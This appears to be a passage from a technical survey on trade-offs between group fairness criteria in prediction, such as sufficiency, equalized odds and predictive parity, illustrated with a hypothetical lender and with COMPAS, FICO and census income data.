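### What happens when the group is removed

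Some developers delete the group from the data in the hope of making predictions fairer, a practice known as fairness through unawareness. The remaining features may then no longer carry everything the group reveals about the label. A prediction based on features X cannot reveal more about the group than the features do, so I(A;R) is at most I(A;X). Putting this into the identity gives

deviation from sufficiency ≥ deviation from separation + I(A;Y) − I(A;X).

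If the features reveal less about the group than the label does, the right-hand side is positive and no predictor can satisfy sufficiency.

For example, suppose the lender knows only whether each applicant has a savings account, and 60% of Blue applicants and 40% of Green ones have one. The account reveals 0.029 bits about the group, slightly less than the 0.030 bits that repayment reveals, so sufficiency is out of reach. Ordinary arithmetic confirms this for a lender who approves everyone with an account. Each group's base rate is an average of its PPV and FOR, so equal PPVs and FORs would require

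0.6 × PPV + 0.4 × FOR = 50%

0.4 × PPV + 0.6 × FOR = 30%.

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the PPV must exceed the FOR by 100 points, so the PPV is 100% and the FOR is zero. But the Blue base rate would then be 60%, not 50%.

Features that reveal more about the group than the label does may still not be enough, because meeting this condition removes only one obstacle. In one of Benger and Ligett's simulations with such features, some predictors did satisfy sufficiency, but as deviation from separation increased, the smallest achievable deviation from sufficiency fell and then rose again. Detailed records often contain many traces of group membership, so sufficiency is more likely to be impossible when the lender has only a few features. It can also become impossible later, because each processing step can reduce but not increase what a prediction reveals about the group.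 Once this information falls below I(A;Y), no later step can restore sufficiency.

### Bounds on error rates and predictive values

A lender who wants to keep gaps below five percentage points needs limits expressed in rates, not bits. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem in 2016. If calibration and the two balance conditions nearly hold, then either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The tolerances in this version limit the ratio between two quantities, not the difference. Later papers relate the size of the gaps more directly to base rates and accuracy.

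Smola and Smola start from each group's average score. Let m be the amount by which a group's base rate exceeds its average score, so that m is zero for a calibrated score. Let d₁ be the difference between the average scores of Blue and Green people with positive labels, and d₀ the same difference for people with negative labels. For a yes-or-no decision, the average score is simply the approval rate, and d₁ and d₀ are the gaps in TPR and FPR. Writing FNR for 1 − TPR, they obtain the equation

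(p_Blue − p_Green) × (FNR_Blue + FPR_Blue) = (m_Blue − m_Green) + p_Green·d₁ + (1 − p_Green)·d₀.

For scores, FNR is how far the average score falls below 1 among positives, and FPR is how far it rises above 0 among negatives. A matching equation holds with the groups swapped.

Under equalized odds, the left-hand side for the lender is 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.10. On the right, d₁ and d₀ are zero. The lender approves 45% of Blue applicants although 50% would repay, and 35% of Green applicants although 30% would repay, so m_Blue − m_Green is 0.05 − (−0.05) = 0.10. More generally, the gaps on the right can all be small only if the base rates are close or the error rates are low. With a calibrated score and balance gaps of at most 5 points, the lender's FNR and FPR would have to add up to at most 0.05 / 0.2 = 25%, and halving the permitted gaps would halve that limit.

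This adds to the 2016 theorem a simple numerical limit proportional to the tolerances. ProPublica's counts for COMPAS show how far a tool can be from that limit. The base-rate gap was 12 points, and the error rates for Black defendants were 28% and 45%, so the left-hand side is about 9 points. On the right, the gaps in error rates contribute 21 points. The other term is −12 points, because the tool rated more Black defendants as higher risk than had new arrests, but fewer white defendants as higher risk than had new arrests. The equation permits decisions with the same error rates for Black defendants and gaps adding up to 9 points instead of 33, but it doesn't show whether the data allowed such decisions.

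The equation is of limited use for predictive parity because it compares each group's average score with its base rate and doesn't directly measure PPV. A lender could approve exactly as many people in each group as would repay, making m zero in both, and still approve many people in one group who would not repay.

Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Impossibility*, prove a bound that does cover predictive values. The main idea is visible in Chouldechova's identity, rearranged to give a group's base odds:

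p / (1 − p) = (FPR / TPR) × [PPV / (1 − PPV)].

The lender's base odds differ by a factor of 7/3 between the groups. Differences in the four quantities on the right (FPR, TPR, PPV and 1 − PPV) must together produce this factor, so at least one of them must differ between the groups by a factor of at least about 1.24, the fourth root of 7/3. For COMPAS, the corresponding figure is 1.13.

Greater accuracy doesn't reduce this ratio, but it can make the ratio unimportant. False positive rates of 0.1% and 0.2% differ by a factor of two, yet both are tiny. Gultchin and colleagues therefore use a tolerance that allows two rates to differ by a factor of e^ε plus a much smaller fixed amount, δ. They assume that each group's base rate and approval rate stay away from 0 and 1. If a classifier meets both separation and sufficiency within this tolerance, then one of the following holds:

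- TPR, PPV and their counterparts for negative predictions are all close to 100% in both groups.
- These rates are all close to zero, so reversing the classifier's answers would make it nearly perfect.
- The groups have nearly equal base odds.

"Close" means within a constant multiple of ε + δ/ε, but the theorem gives no value for the constant. It shows how the limit behaves as the tolerance shrinks, but a lender cannot use it to determine whether gaps of five points are possible.

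The improvement over the 2016 theorem is in the measure of accuracy. Gultchin and colleagues trace the earlier result to the quantity γ = TPR × PPV + FNR × FOR, which is 1 only for a perfect or perfectly reversed classifier. They point out that γ can be close to 1 for other classifiers. Suppose 98 of 100 people have positive labels, and a classifier marks two people positive and the other 98 negative, but is right about only one person in each set. Its PPV is 50%, yet γ is 0.985. The example relies on an extreme base rate, since γ can never be lower than the base rate, but it shows why a high γ is hard to interpret.

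A fairly accurate classifier can keep both gaps small, and Gultchin and colleagues also present their theorem as good news for this reason. The theorem proves the converse, that small gaps require accuracy or similar base rates, but a direct calculation supports their claim. If the lender had a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% in both groups, the PPVs would be 95% and 89%, and the FORs 5% and 2%.

These results also suggest asking whether any other model with accuracy and calibration similar to COMPAS's had smaller gaps in error rates, rather than which side had chosen the right criterion. If none did, COMPAS's gaps would at least have been as small as possible at that level of accuracy and calibration.

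### A bound that can vanish

Roh and colleagues give another bound in an appendix, for equalized odds together with what they call predictive parity, which in their definition covers both positive and negative predictions. They assume that no rate differs between the groups by more than ε. Their argument uses the fact that

PPV = TPR × base rate / approval rate.

If two groups have the same TPR and PPV, the ratio of base rate to approval rate must also be the same in both, which is essentially what Thorndike asked for in 1971. The inequality turns a difference between these ratios into a minimum value for ε. For positive predictions and the Blue group it reads

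ε ≥ TPR_Blue × | P(Y=1) − p_Blue × P(Ŷ=1) / P(Ŷ=1 | Blue) | / [ P(Ŷ=1, Green) + P(Y=1, Green) ].

With equalized odds and groups of equal size, the bound is 0.7 × |0.40 − 0.50 × 0.40/0.45| / (0.175 + 0.15), or about 0.096, so at least one gap must be 9.6 points or more. The actual PPV gap is 18 points, so the bound holds but is loose.

This bound is easier to apply than the 2016 theorem because it uses ordinary percentage-point differences and covers PPV. But it depends on how many people the lender approves, and it can fall to zero. If the lender approved 50% of Blue applicants and 30% of Green ones, matching each group's base rate, the minimum ε would be zero however poor the lender's predictions were. The exact theorem would still rule out equality on all the rates unless prediction was perfect. Roh and colleagues write only that they "suspect" the label-group correlation limits how well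 the two criteria can be met together.

The role of base rates is clearer in their result for equalized odds combined with equal approval rates, a criterion known as demographic or statistical parity. If the approval rates and error rates each differ by at most ε, then

base-rate gap × |TPR − FPR| ≤ 2ε.

Smola and Smola prove essentially the same limit in a more general form. If the lender's error rates are equal across groups and the base rates differ by 20 points, its approval rates have to differ by 10 points, because its TPR exceeds its FPR by 50 points. With the population shares of group and outcome fixed, a stronger correlation between label and group therefore makes this particular conflict worse.

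Smola and Smola tested how closely real decisions can approach the limit, using income data for men and women, COMPAS data, and census data from California. For each group they chose randomized thresholds that maximized TPR − FPR for a given total gap in approval and error rates. The rules followed the limit until TPR − FPR reached the maximum possible with exactly equal error rates. In all 30 combinations of dataset and random split, that maximum equaled the best that any threshold rule could do for the group that was harder to predict. Allowing unequal error rates improved predictions only for the other group.

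### How many criteria would be enough

Many fairness criteria compare the average of some quantity across groups, such as the share of people approved. Smola and Smola's main theorem is that if the features of two groups have different distributions, then for any finite list of such criteria that a model passes, there is another that it fails.

The theorem needs some care when read as a claim about fairness, because two groups of applicants may differ in ways that have no bearing on a loan. A criterion that detects such a difference does not necessarily reveal an injustice. Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters depends on the application.

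The theorem also leads to an approximate version of the conflict between calibration and separation. Suppose a calibrated score passes the m most informative tests of separation for each outcome. The average distance between score and outcome in each group is then at most

1 / (√(m + 1) × base-rate gap).

With the lender's gap of 20 points, bringing this limit down to 0.25 would take 399 tests. The formula is very conservative because it has to hold for every possible score, but it explains why a calibrated score can pass a handful of tests for equal error rates without being accurate.

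### Where the two criteria overlap

The information identity gives the difference between the two deviations, but does not show whether reducing one would also reduce the other. Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, divide the information that the prediction and the label together carry about the group into four parts. One part is available only from the prediction, one only from the label, and one from either. The last part, called synergy, appears only when someone knows both. They show that

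deviation from separation = part only in the prediction + synergy

deviation from sufficiency = part only in the label + synergy.

Synergy is therefore the part that the two deviations share, so removing it reduces both. In Hamman and Dutta's example, half of each group is qualified, and an employer accepts the qualified candidates from one group and the unqualified candidates from the other. Knowing only the decision or only the qualification gives no information about a candidate's group, but knowing both identifies it. The deviations from equalized odds and predictive parity are each one bit, all of it synergy, and both would fall to zero if the employer accepted the qualified candidates from both groups.

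Once equalized odds holds, the synergy is zero, so no such easy improvement remains. The lender's groups reveal 0.0303 bits about repayment. Its decisions also reveal 0.0075 of those bits, and the other 0.0228 are found only in the label. Moving information from the label-only part to the shared part brings the lender closer to sufficiency but makes the approval rates more unequal. Researchers have proposed more than one definition of the information that only one source provides, and the sizes of the four parts generally depend on which definition is used. The formulas for the deviations hold under any of them.

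Hamman and Dutta measured the parts for neural networks trained with different fairness penalties to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the group. In this dataset, gender and income share 0.037 bits of information.

| Penalty during training | Deviation from separation | Deviation from sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 0.001 | 0.027 |
| Sufficiency | 0.015 | 0.019 |
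| Both | 0.000 | 0.037 |

Of the three networks, the one trained to reduce both gaps deviated most from sufficiency. Its predictions no longer carried any information about gender, so all 0.037 bits remained in the label, as they would if the network had predicted the same thing for everyone. The network trained with the sufficiency penalty alone had about half that deviation, so the poor result came from the training, not a mathematical limit.

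## Giving priority to equal predictive values

A lender that cannot close both gaps can choose which one to close. The case for equal predictive values starts from the fact that a loan officer or a judge sees the prediction but not the outcome, and needs to know how often such predictions come true. If approved Blue applicants repay 78% of the time and approved Green applicants 60% of the time, a loan officer who knows this has a reason to treat the two groups differently, for example by charging Green borrowers more. Equal predictive values remove that reason. Northpointe defended COMPAS on similar grounds. Grazioso and colleagues single out the PPV because decision makers usually most want a guarantee that positive predictions are correct, for example that the patient is sick or that the borrower will repay.

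A practical argument also favors predictive parity. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) point out in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* that a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The lender therefore cannot measure its TPR or FPR directly, but it can measure its PPV, which involves only approved applicants. This argument supports predictive parity in the narrow sense but not sufficiency, which also requires equal FORs, because the FOR depends on the refused applicants.

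Supporters can also argue that equal predictive values are cheap, since ordinary training moves towards them even when nobody asks it to.

### What ordinary training achieves

Most developers train a model to make its predictions as accurate as possible on average, without any requirement about groups. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, showed when this produces scores that are nearly calibrated within groups. They define two gaps:

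- The calibration gap compares each person's score with the actual share of positives among members of the same group who have that score, and averages the difference over everyone.
- The sufficiency gap compares that share with the share of positives among all people who have the score, whatever their group.

Their benchmark is an ideal score, which equals the true chance of a positive label given a person's features and group. The excess risk of a model is the amount by which its average loss exceeds that of the ideal score. The theorem is that both gaps are at most

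4 × √(excess risk / κ),

where κ depends on how the developer measures loss and equals 1 for squared error.

For squared error, the calibration gap is at most √(excess risk). Among members of one group who receive the same score, the share with a positive label is the average of their true chances, so the calibration error at that score is at most the average distance between score and true chance. An average distance never exceeds the square root of the average squared distance, and the average squared distance here equals the excess risk. The factor of 4 allows for the sufficiency gap and for other kinds of loss.

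Suppose a lender knows nothing about its applicants and gives everyone a score of 40%, the overall base rate. The true rates are 50% for Blue applicants and 30% for Green ones, so the calibration gap is 10 percentage points. The ideal score would use group membership, giving Blue applicants 50% and Green applicants 30%. The excess risk is therefore 0.1² = 0.01, and its square root is 0.1, the same as the gap.

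More data would not help this lender, which shows why the theorem doesn't guarantee calibration in every case. Liu and colleagues give three conditions for a small excess risk: the family of models must be rich enough to include a good score, there must be enough training examples, and the features must approximately predict the group. The model doesn't need the group itself as an input, but without it the third condition can fail. That failure matters only where the group adds information about the label that the features lack.

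Small groups have weaker protection, because errors about them add little to the average loss. With an excess squared error of 0.0025, the calibration gap over the whole population is at most 5 points, but in a group that is 5% of the population it could be as large as 22 points. Liu and colleagues also proved that the square root is unavoidable in the worst case. They constructed problems where, with n training examples, the excess risk shrinks as 1/n but the gaps shrink only as 1/√n, so halving the gaps takes four times as much data.

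The same training keeps a model away from separation. Liu and colleagues measure the separation gap by taking people with the same label and comparing each group's average score with the average over all groups. For the ideal score, this gap is at least

(share of the label's variance that remains unpredictable) × (average distance of a group's base rate from the overall rate).

The lender's base rates are each 10 points from the overall 40%. If the features and group leave half of the variance unexplained, the ideal score has a separation gap of at least 5 points. A model with excess risk may have a smaller gap, but better training rules this out.

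Liu and colleagues tested this on census data for 48,842 people, with a logistic regression that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They divided the scores into ten bands and compared the share of high earners in each band across groups. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped in every band, both between men and women and between racial groups, even when the model had no access to sex or race. This is a fairly weak test, because intervals for small groups are wide and overlap easily. Better evidence is that the sufficiency gap fell along with the loss as the training set grew, and approached zero for race, while the separation gap did not fall.

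Liu and colleagues argue that calibration is an adequate standard of fairness only for someone who already expects unconstrained training to be fair. If unconstrained training tends to produce calibration, a test for calibration will seldom detect a harm that such training causes. Scores can also be perfectly calibrated within groups while ignoring everything about an applicant except their group, as when every Blue applicant is given 50% and every Green applicant 30%.

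### Why one threshold is not enough

These results are about scores, but a lender has to turn scores into approvals. Suppose it has perfectly calibrated scores for 1,000 Blue and 1,000 Green applicants.

| Score | Blue applicants | Green applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 30 |
| 60% | 200 | 240 |
| 30% | 300 | 280 |
| 10% | 200 | 450 |

If the lender approves everyone with a score above 50%, 390 of the 500 approved Blue applicants repay (78%), compared with 171 of the 270 approved Green ones (63%). The FORs are 22% for Blue applicants and 18% for Green ones. The PPVs differ because most approved Blue applicants have a score of 90%, while most approved Green ones have a score of 60%. By contrast, if the scores satisfied separation, the decisions based on them would too.

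*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) examines whether applying thresholds to calibrated scores can equalize predictive values. When both groups have the same possible scores, a single threshold is guaranteed to equalize PPVs only if it approves nobody below the top score. With a separate threshold for each group, the lender can equalize either the PPVs or the FORs, if it may also randomize among applicants exactly at the threshold. In general it cannot equalize both, even when base rates are equal, for instance when one group's scores spread evenly from 10% to 90% and the other's cluster around 50%.

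In the example, the lender could make the PPVs equal by also approving 220 of the 300 Blue applicants with a score of 30%. Both PPVs would be 63%, but the Blue FOR would fall to 16%. The lender could instead approve only the 30 Green applicants with a score of 90% and 20 of those with 60%. Both PPVs would then be 78%, but Green approvals would drop from 270 to 50, and the Green FOR would rise to 27%.

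The second option shows how equalizing PPVs can hold the disadvantaged group to a higher standard, which Canetti and colleagues describe as a social justice problem. They found the same pattern in the COMPAS data, where thresholds that equalized PPVs were more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants.

A single threshold sometimes gives equal PPVs by luck. In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) trained their own model on ProPublica's data and varied the weight given to each kind of mistake. When a wrongful detention counted ten times as much as a wrongful release, the best threshold was 85%, and the PPV was 92% for both white and non-white defendants. When they reversed the weights, the best threshold for the same model was 15%, and the PPVs were 42% and 50%, respectively. Calling a risk tool fair because its PPVs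 match at one threshold is therefore misleading, as Baumann and colleagues argue against Northpointe.

### The most accurate rule with equal PPVs

Zeng and colleagues asked which rule makes the fewest costly mistakes among all those with equal PPVs. Let c be the weight on approving a bad loan and 1 − c the weight on refusing a good one. With no fairness requirement, the best rule is to approve everyone whose chance of repaying is above c. Zeng and colleagues found a condition under which the best fair rule is also a threshold, although a different one for each group:

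lowest PPV in any group under the unconstrained rule ≥ highest base rate in any group.

The lender in the table meets this condition, because its lowest PPV is 63% and the highest base rate is 50%. If both mistakes cost the same, its most accurate rule with equal PPVs approves only 50 Green applicants, and accuracy falls from 77.6% to 75.4%. The condition always holds when every base rate is below c, for example when bad loans are very costly or a college has far fewer places than applicants.

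When the condition fails, the best rule may reject a group's most qualified members. A threshold approves the people most likely to repay, so it cannot bring a group's PPV below the group's base rate. Suppose a small group has a higher base rate than the PPV the lender would choose for a much larger group. To match the PPVs with thresholds, the lender would have to be much stricter with the large group and lose many profitable loans. It loses less by lowering the small group's PPV, which it can do while still approving many people if it refuses the group's best applicants. Zeng and colleagues proved that if the larger group makes up enough of the population, and a mild technical condition holds, no optimal rule simply sets a threshold for each group.

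In an example from Baumann and colleagues, a bank earns 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so without a fairness requirement it lends to anyone with more than a 30% chance of repaying. The base rates of its two groups of applicants are 39% and 60%.

| | Group with 39% base rate | Group with 60% base rate | PPV in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of equal size | approve above 44% | approve above 8% | 60% |
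| Higher-rate group one tenth the size of the other | approve above 37% | approve below 84% | 56% |

In the first case, the group with the lower base rate has to meet a far higher standard than the other. In the second, the bank refuses the members of the smaller group who are most likely to repay and lends to those who are almost certain to default. Hardly anyone would call this rule fair, even though it equalizes PPVs at the highest possible profit.

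Zeng and colleagues' method, FairBayes-DPP, checks for this situation. It estimates each person's chance of a positive label with an ordinary model and tests the condition on the data. If the condition fails, Zeng and colleagues recommend a different measure of fairness. Otherwise, the method tries many thresholds for one group, finds thresholds that give the other groups the same PPV, and keeps the combination with the lowest cost.

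The method reduces accuracy only slightly when the condition holds. In simulated data with base rates of 20% and 60%, it reduced the average PPV gap from 11.3 to 3.8 points, and accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.8%. The remaining gap is mostly sampling error, since the method left a gap of about 5 points even when the base rates were equal. Zeng and colleagues also tested it on photographs of celebrities, with models that predicted features such as bangs or a big nose. For the label "attractive", the PPV gap between men and women fell from 16.9 to 7.5 points with almost no change in accuracy. For "big lips", it fell from 11.5 to 2.3 points, and accuracy fell by about one point. The condition did not hold for one label, "young".

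### Equalizing PPV and FOR together

FairBayes-DPP leaves FORs unequal. Baumann and colleagues proved that the best rule with equal PPVs and equal FORs is unfair within every group but one, because it refuses some people and approves less qualified members of the same group. Their analysis assumes that scores can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas COMPAS scores have only ten values. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett gave an algorithm that finds the best such rule when scores have a limited number of values. It needs only the calibrated scores and each person's group.

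Suppose the lender has better records on Blue applicants, and its calibrated scores take two values in each group. Of the 1,000 Blue applicants, 500 score 90% and 500 score 10%. Of the 1,000 Green applicants, 250 score 75% and 750 score 15%. The base rates are still 50% and 30%. If the lender approves everyone above 50%, the PPV is 90% for Blue and 75% for Green, and the FOR is 10% for Blue and 15% for Green.

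**The algorithm finds which pairs of PPV and FOR are possible in each group.** It treats each pair as a point on a graph. For a given approval rate, approving people in order of their scores gives the highest possible PPV and the lowest possible FOR. If the cutoff falls among people with the same score, the lender chooses among them at random. Approving the same number of people by lottery gives a PPV and an FOR that both equal the base rate. Mixing the two methods can give any point on the straight line between their results. The lines for all approval rates together form the group's feasible region. With only two score values, the region is a rectangle. Blue's PPV can range from 50% to 90% and its FOR from 10% to 50%, while Green's PPV can range from 30% to 75% and its FOR from 15% to 30%.

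A rule satisfies sufficiency if both groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false omission rate (FOR), so the lender can use only combinations that are achievable for both groups. Here, these are PPVs from 50% to 75% with FORs from 15% to 30%.

**Trace the boundary.** With more score values, each region has a curved boundary made of several pieces. On each piece, the lender approves everyone above some score s and a fraction of those who have exactly that score. Let p be the group's base rate. Let c be the sum, over all higher scores, of the share of the group with that score times the distance of the score from s. If m is the group's approval rate, then

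PPV = s + c / m

FOR = [(p − c) × PPV − s × p] / (PPV − s − c).

At each PPV, the boundary of the shared region is the higher of the two groups' lowest possible FORs. Benger and Ligett's program can trace this boundary exactly, piece by piece, instead of testing a grid of points. This is possible because the two groups' lowest-FOR curves cross at most twice on any piece, and solving a quadratic equation gives the crossings.

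**Choose a point.** If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the error rate over everyone is

overall base rate + overall approval rate × (1 − 2 × PPV).

At any given approval rate, a higher PPV means fewer errors, so the most accurate rule lies on the boundary. The lender may instead prefer the rule that comes closest to equalized odds. Benger and Ligett measure the distance from equalized odds as the average difference between each group's TPR or FPR and the overall rate, in percentage points rather than bits. This difference also falls as the PPV rises at a given approval rate, so the same search finds the best rule. In the example, both aims lead to the same corner, with a PPV of 75% and an FOR of 15%.

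**Mixing a threshold with chance.** Green applicants are already at that corner, so nothing changes for them. The lender must approve 583 Blue applicants, so that the weighted average of a 75% PPV and a 15% FOR equals their 50% base rate. Approving the 583 with the highest scores would give a PPV of 79% and an FOR of 10%, which is more accurate than the target. So for each Blue applicant, the lender follows the ranking with probability 87.5% and otherwise approves at random with probability 58.3%.

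On average, the lender now refuses 26 of the 500 Blue applicants with a score of 90% and approves 109 of the 500 with a score of 10%. Overall accuracy falls from 86% to 81%. The Blue FPR rises from 10% to 29%, while the Green FPR stays at 9%. Requiring sufficiency has made decisions about Blue applicants less reliable without helping any Green applicant.

### Results for credit, COMPAS and income data

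Benger and Ligett tried the algorithm on three datasets. The first contains FICO credit scores for white and Black borrowers, where a positive label means the borrower did not default. The second is ProPublica's COMPAS data. In the third, a logistic regression predicts whether Californians earn more than $50,000, and the groups are men and women. Table cells with two values list them for white and Black people, or for men and women.

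| Data and rule | PPV | FOR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, threshold of 50% | 91%, 79% | 20%, 13% | 88.19% |
| FICO, most accurate with sufficiency | 91% | 23% | 86.76% |
| FICO, closest to equalized odds with sufficiency | 93% | 26% | 86.59% |
| COMPAS, threshold of 50% | 66%, 68% | 33%, 36% | 66.29% |
| COMPAS, most accurate with sufficiency | 64% | 33% | 65.63% |
| COMPAS, closest to equalized odds with sufficiency | 68% | 36% | 65.26% |
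| California, threshold of 50% | 79.6%, 76.0% | 17.3%, 14.0% | 81.90% |
| California, most accurate with sufficiency | 77.6%, 77.7% | 15.5%, 15.5% | 81.67% |

Requiring sufficiency reduced accuracy by less than one and a half points in every case. Among the rules that satisfy sufficiency, choosing the one closest to equalized odds instead of the most accurate one reduced accuracy by less than another half point.

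The loss of accuracy is small, but the rules disadvantage Black applicants and defendants. In the FICO data, Black applicants' PPV rises from 79% to 91% because the rule sets a higher threshold for them. Of the Black applicants it refuses, 23% would not have defaulted, compared with 13% before. White applicants' PPV hardly changes. In the COMPAS data, the most accurate rule with sufficiency flags every Black defendant with a score of at least 5. The nearest plain threshold for white defendants is 6, so a Black defendant with a score of 5 is at a disadvantage. Canetti and colleagues found the same pattern for PPV alone.

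The COMPAS figures also assume that defendants with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups. For each score from 1 to 10, Benger and Ligett used the rate among all defendants with that score. ProPublica's counts suggest that this assumption is only roughly true, so the actual PPVs and FORs would probably differ slightly.

The California test is closer to real use because the program had to estimate calibrated scores from data. Benger and Ligett divided the data at random into training and test sets 100 times. Each time, they sorted the model's predictions for each sex into 100 bins and used the share of high earners in each bin as the score. On the test sets, the average PPV gap fell from 3.6 points to 0.5, and the average FOR gap fell from 3.3 points to 0.4.

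Benger and Ligett proved that if no score is wrong by more than ε, neither gap can exceed 2ε. When they used a tenth of the data to calibrate the California scores, the gaps usually remained below one point. However, the bound depends on the largest error at any score, and errors are hard to estimate for scores that few people receive.

### Lotteries, group membership and many groups

Randomization is the most visible drawback of the algorithm. Two applicants from the same group with the same score can receive different answers, and someone with a lower score can get a loan while someone with a higher score is refused. This is hard to defend to the person who was refused, since the algorithm randomizes only to make a group average match.

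Canetti and colleagues offer an alternative in which the lender defers some decisions. Each group has two thresholds. The lender approves applicants above the upper one, refuses those below the lower one, and sends everyone in between to another decision maker, such as a human expert with more information. They prove that there are always thresholds that equalize both PPV and FOR among the cases the lender decides. A different method of choosing whom to defer can also equalize TPR and FPR among these cases.

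Deferring decisions doesn't remove the conflict, because the deferred applicants also need an answer, and the impossibility results apply to the whole process. The method that equalizes all four rates may also defer people whose scores leave little doubt about the outcome, and someone has to decide which group will face more delays. In their COMPAS experiments, Canetti and colleagues tried deferring only white defendants, only Black defendants, and equal shares of both.

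Another objection is that the decision maker has to know each person's group and treat groups differently. Ordinary training can produce nearly calibrated scores without this information, but the thresholds of Zeng and colleagues and the mixtures of Benger and Ligett both depend on it. A lender barred by law or its own policy from using group membership cannot apply either method as it stands. Guessing the group from other features would introduce new errors, and applying a single threshold to calibrated scores would not ensure equal predictive values.

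Exact sufficiency also becomes harder to achieve with more groups. The shared PPV must be at least as high as the highest base rate, and it cannot exceed any group's highest score. Suppose the lender in the two-score example adds a third group, in which 80% of applicants would repay. The PPV would have to be at least 80%, but no selection of Green applicants can have a PPV above 75%, so no solution exists. Baumann and colleagues add that even when a solution exists, a smaller shared region tends to require more unfairness within groups.

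A solution always exists if the lender may give everyone in a group the same answer. With only the original two groups, it could approve every Blue applicant and refuse every Green one. All approved applicants are then Blue and all refused ones are Green, so knowing the group adds nothing to knowing the decision, and the rule meets the formal definition of sufficiency. Benger and Ligett exclude such rules from their main analysis. For cases with many groups, they suggest looking for rules that minimize the differences in PPV and FOR instead of requiring them to be zero.

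## Giving priority to equal error rates

Predictive values matter most to the lender, who knows the prediction but not the outcome. An applicant who would repay worries instead about being refused. When the lender with calibrated scores approved everyone above 50%, it refused 22% of the Blue applicants who would have repaid and 43% of the Green ones. Supporters of equalized odds call this unfair because people who would behave the same way face different risks of a wrong decision depending on their group. The same argument applies to defendants who would not reoffend, and ProPublica based its complaint about COMPAS on it.

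Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds under that name and gave two further reasons for it. First, a perfect classifier always satisfies it. This is an advantage over requiring equal approval rates, which a perfect classifier violates whenever base rates differ, but not over sufficiency, which a perfect classifier also satisfies. Second, equalized odds makes the lender bear more of the loss from poor predictions. A lender that knows little about Green applicants can normally refuse most of them and lose little. Under equalized odds, its poor predictions for that group reduce its profit on everyone, so it has a reason to collect better data.

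### A point that every group can reach

Hardt and colleagues also showed how to adjust a trained model's decisions to meet equalized odds. The method starts from each group's ROC curve, which has only a few points here because the lender's scores take four values.

| Lowest score approved | Blue FPR, TPR | Green FPR, TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6%, 54% | 0.4%, 9% |
| 60% | 22%, 78% | 14%, 57% |
| 30% | 64%, 96% | 42%, 85% |
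| 10% (everyone) | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

By choosing at random between two thresholds, the lender can reach any point on the straight line between their results. This makes available every point between a group's curve and the diagonal, where decisions are no better than chance. Equalized odds requires a single point that lies in both groups' regions. At each FPR, the highest TPR that both groups can reach is on the lower of the two curves, which is the Green curve at any FPR above 1.4%. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best common point is where Green applicants already are, with an FPR of 14% and a TPR of 57%.

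This point lies below the Blue curve, so the lender cannot reach it with a fixed threshold and has to draw one at random for each Blue applicant. One solution approves 80% of the Blue applicants who score 90%, 59% of those who score 60%, and nobody else. It refuses 61 of the 300 Blue applicants with the highest score.

Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only equal TPRs. A lender can usually meet it without random thresholds by picking the threshold in each group that gives the desired TPR.

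| Rule | Blue TPR, FPR | Green TPR, FPR | PPVs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 50% | 78%, 22% | 57%, 14% | 78%, 63% | 77.6% |
| Equal opportunity | 57%, 8% | 57%, 14% | 88%, 63% | 75.9% |
| Equalized odds | 57%, 14% | 57%, 14% | 80%, 63% | 74.3% |

To set up this method, the lender needs only the joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes, not the original features or any retraining. If the score is ideal, meaning that it equals each applicant's true chance of repayment, the method gives the best classifier that satisfies equalized odds. For an imperfect score, Hardt and colleagues show that the extra expected loss is at most 2√2 times the largest difference between its TPR or FPR and the ideal score's, across all thresholds and groups.

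### The FICO study

Hardt and colleagues tried several criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The groups were Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. A positive label meant that a person had not fallen at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. They imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers have a positive label. That rate corresponds to a FICO score of 620, a common cutoff for prime loans.

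| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each race | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Removing that difference cost 7% of the profit. Equalizing the false positive rates as well cost another 13%, because the scores predicted default best for white people and the lender could no longer use this advantage. The lender also became more cautious, so people in every group who would not default were slightly less likely to get a loan than under equal opportunity.

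The ranking is more informative than the percentages. At a score of 620, 18% of people defaulted on at least one account, but the chance of default on any one new loan was about 2%. Hardt and colleagues counted default on any account because the higher default rate made the differences between the criteria easier to see.

### Building the requirement into training

Random thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group when it decides. Other researchers therefore changed the training method so that the model needs this information only while it learns. Three mechanisms from 2016 to 2020 illustrate the main approaches.

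Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, limited a covariance. A model such as logistic regression draws a boundary through the space of features and predicts yes on one side of it. Let d(x) be a person's signed distance from the boundary, and code the label y as +1 or −1. The quantity

g = min(0, y·d(x))

is zero for a correct prediction and negative for a mistake, and it falls further below zero the deeper the person lies on the wrong side. Training then minimizes the usual loss while keeping the covariance between group and g within a tolerance c. One such limit, computed on people with negative labels, targets the FPR gap, and another, computed on those with positive labels, targets the TPR gap.

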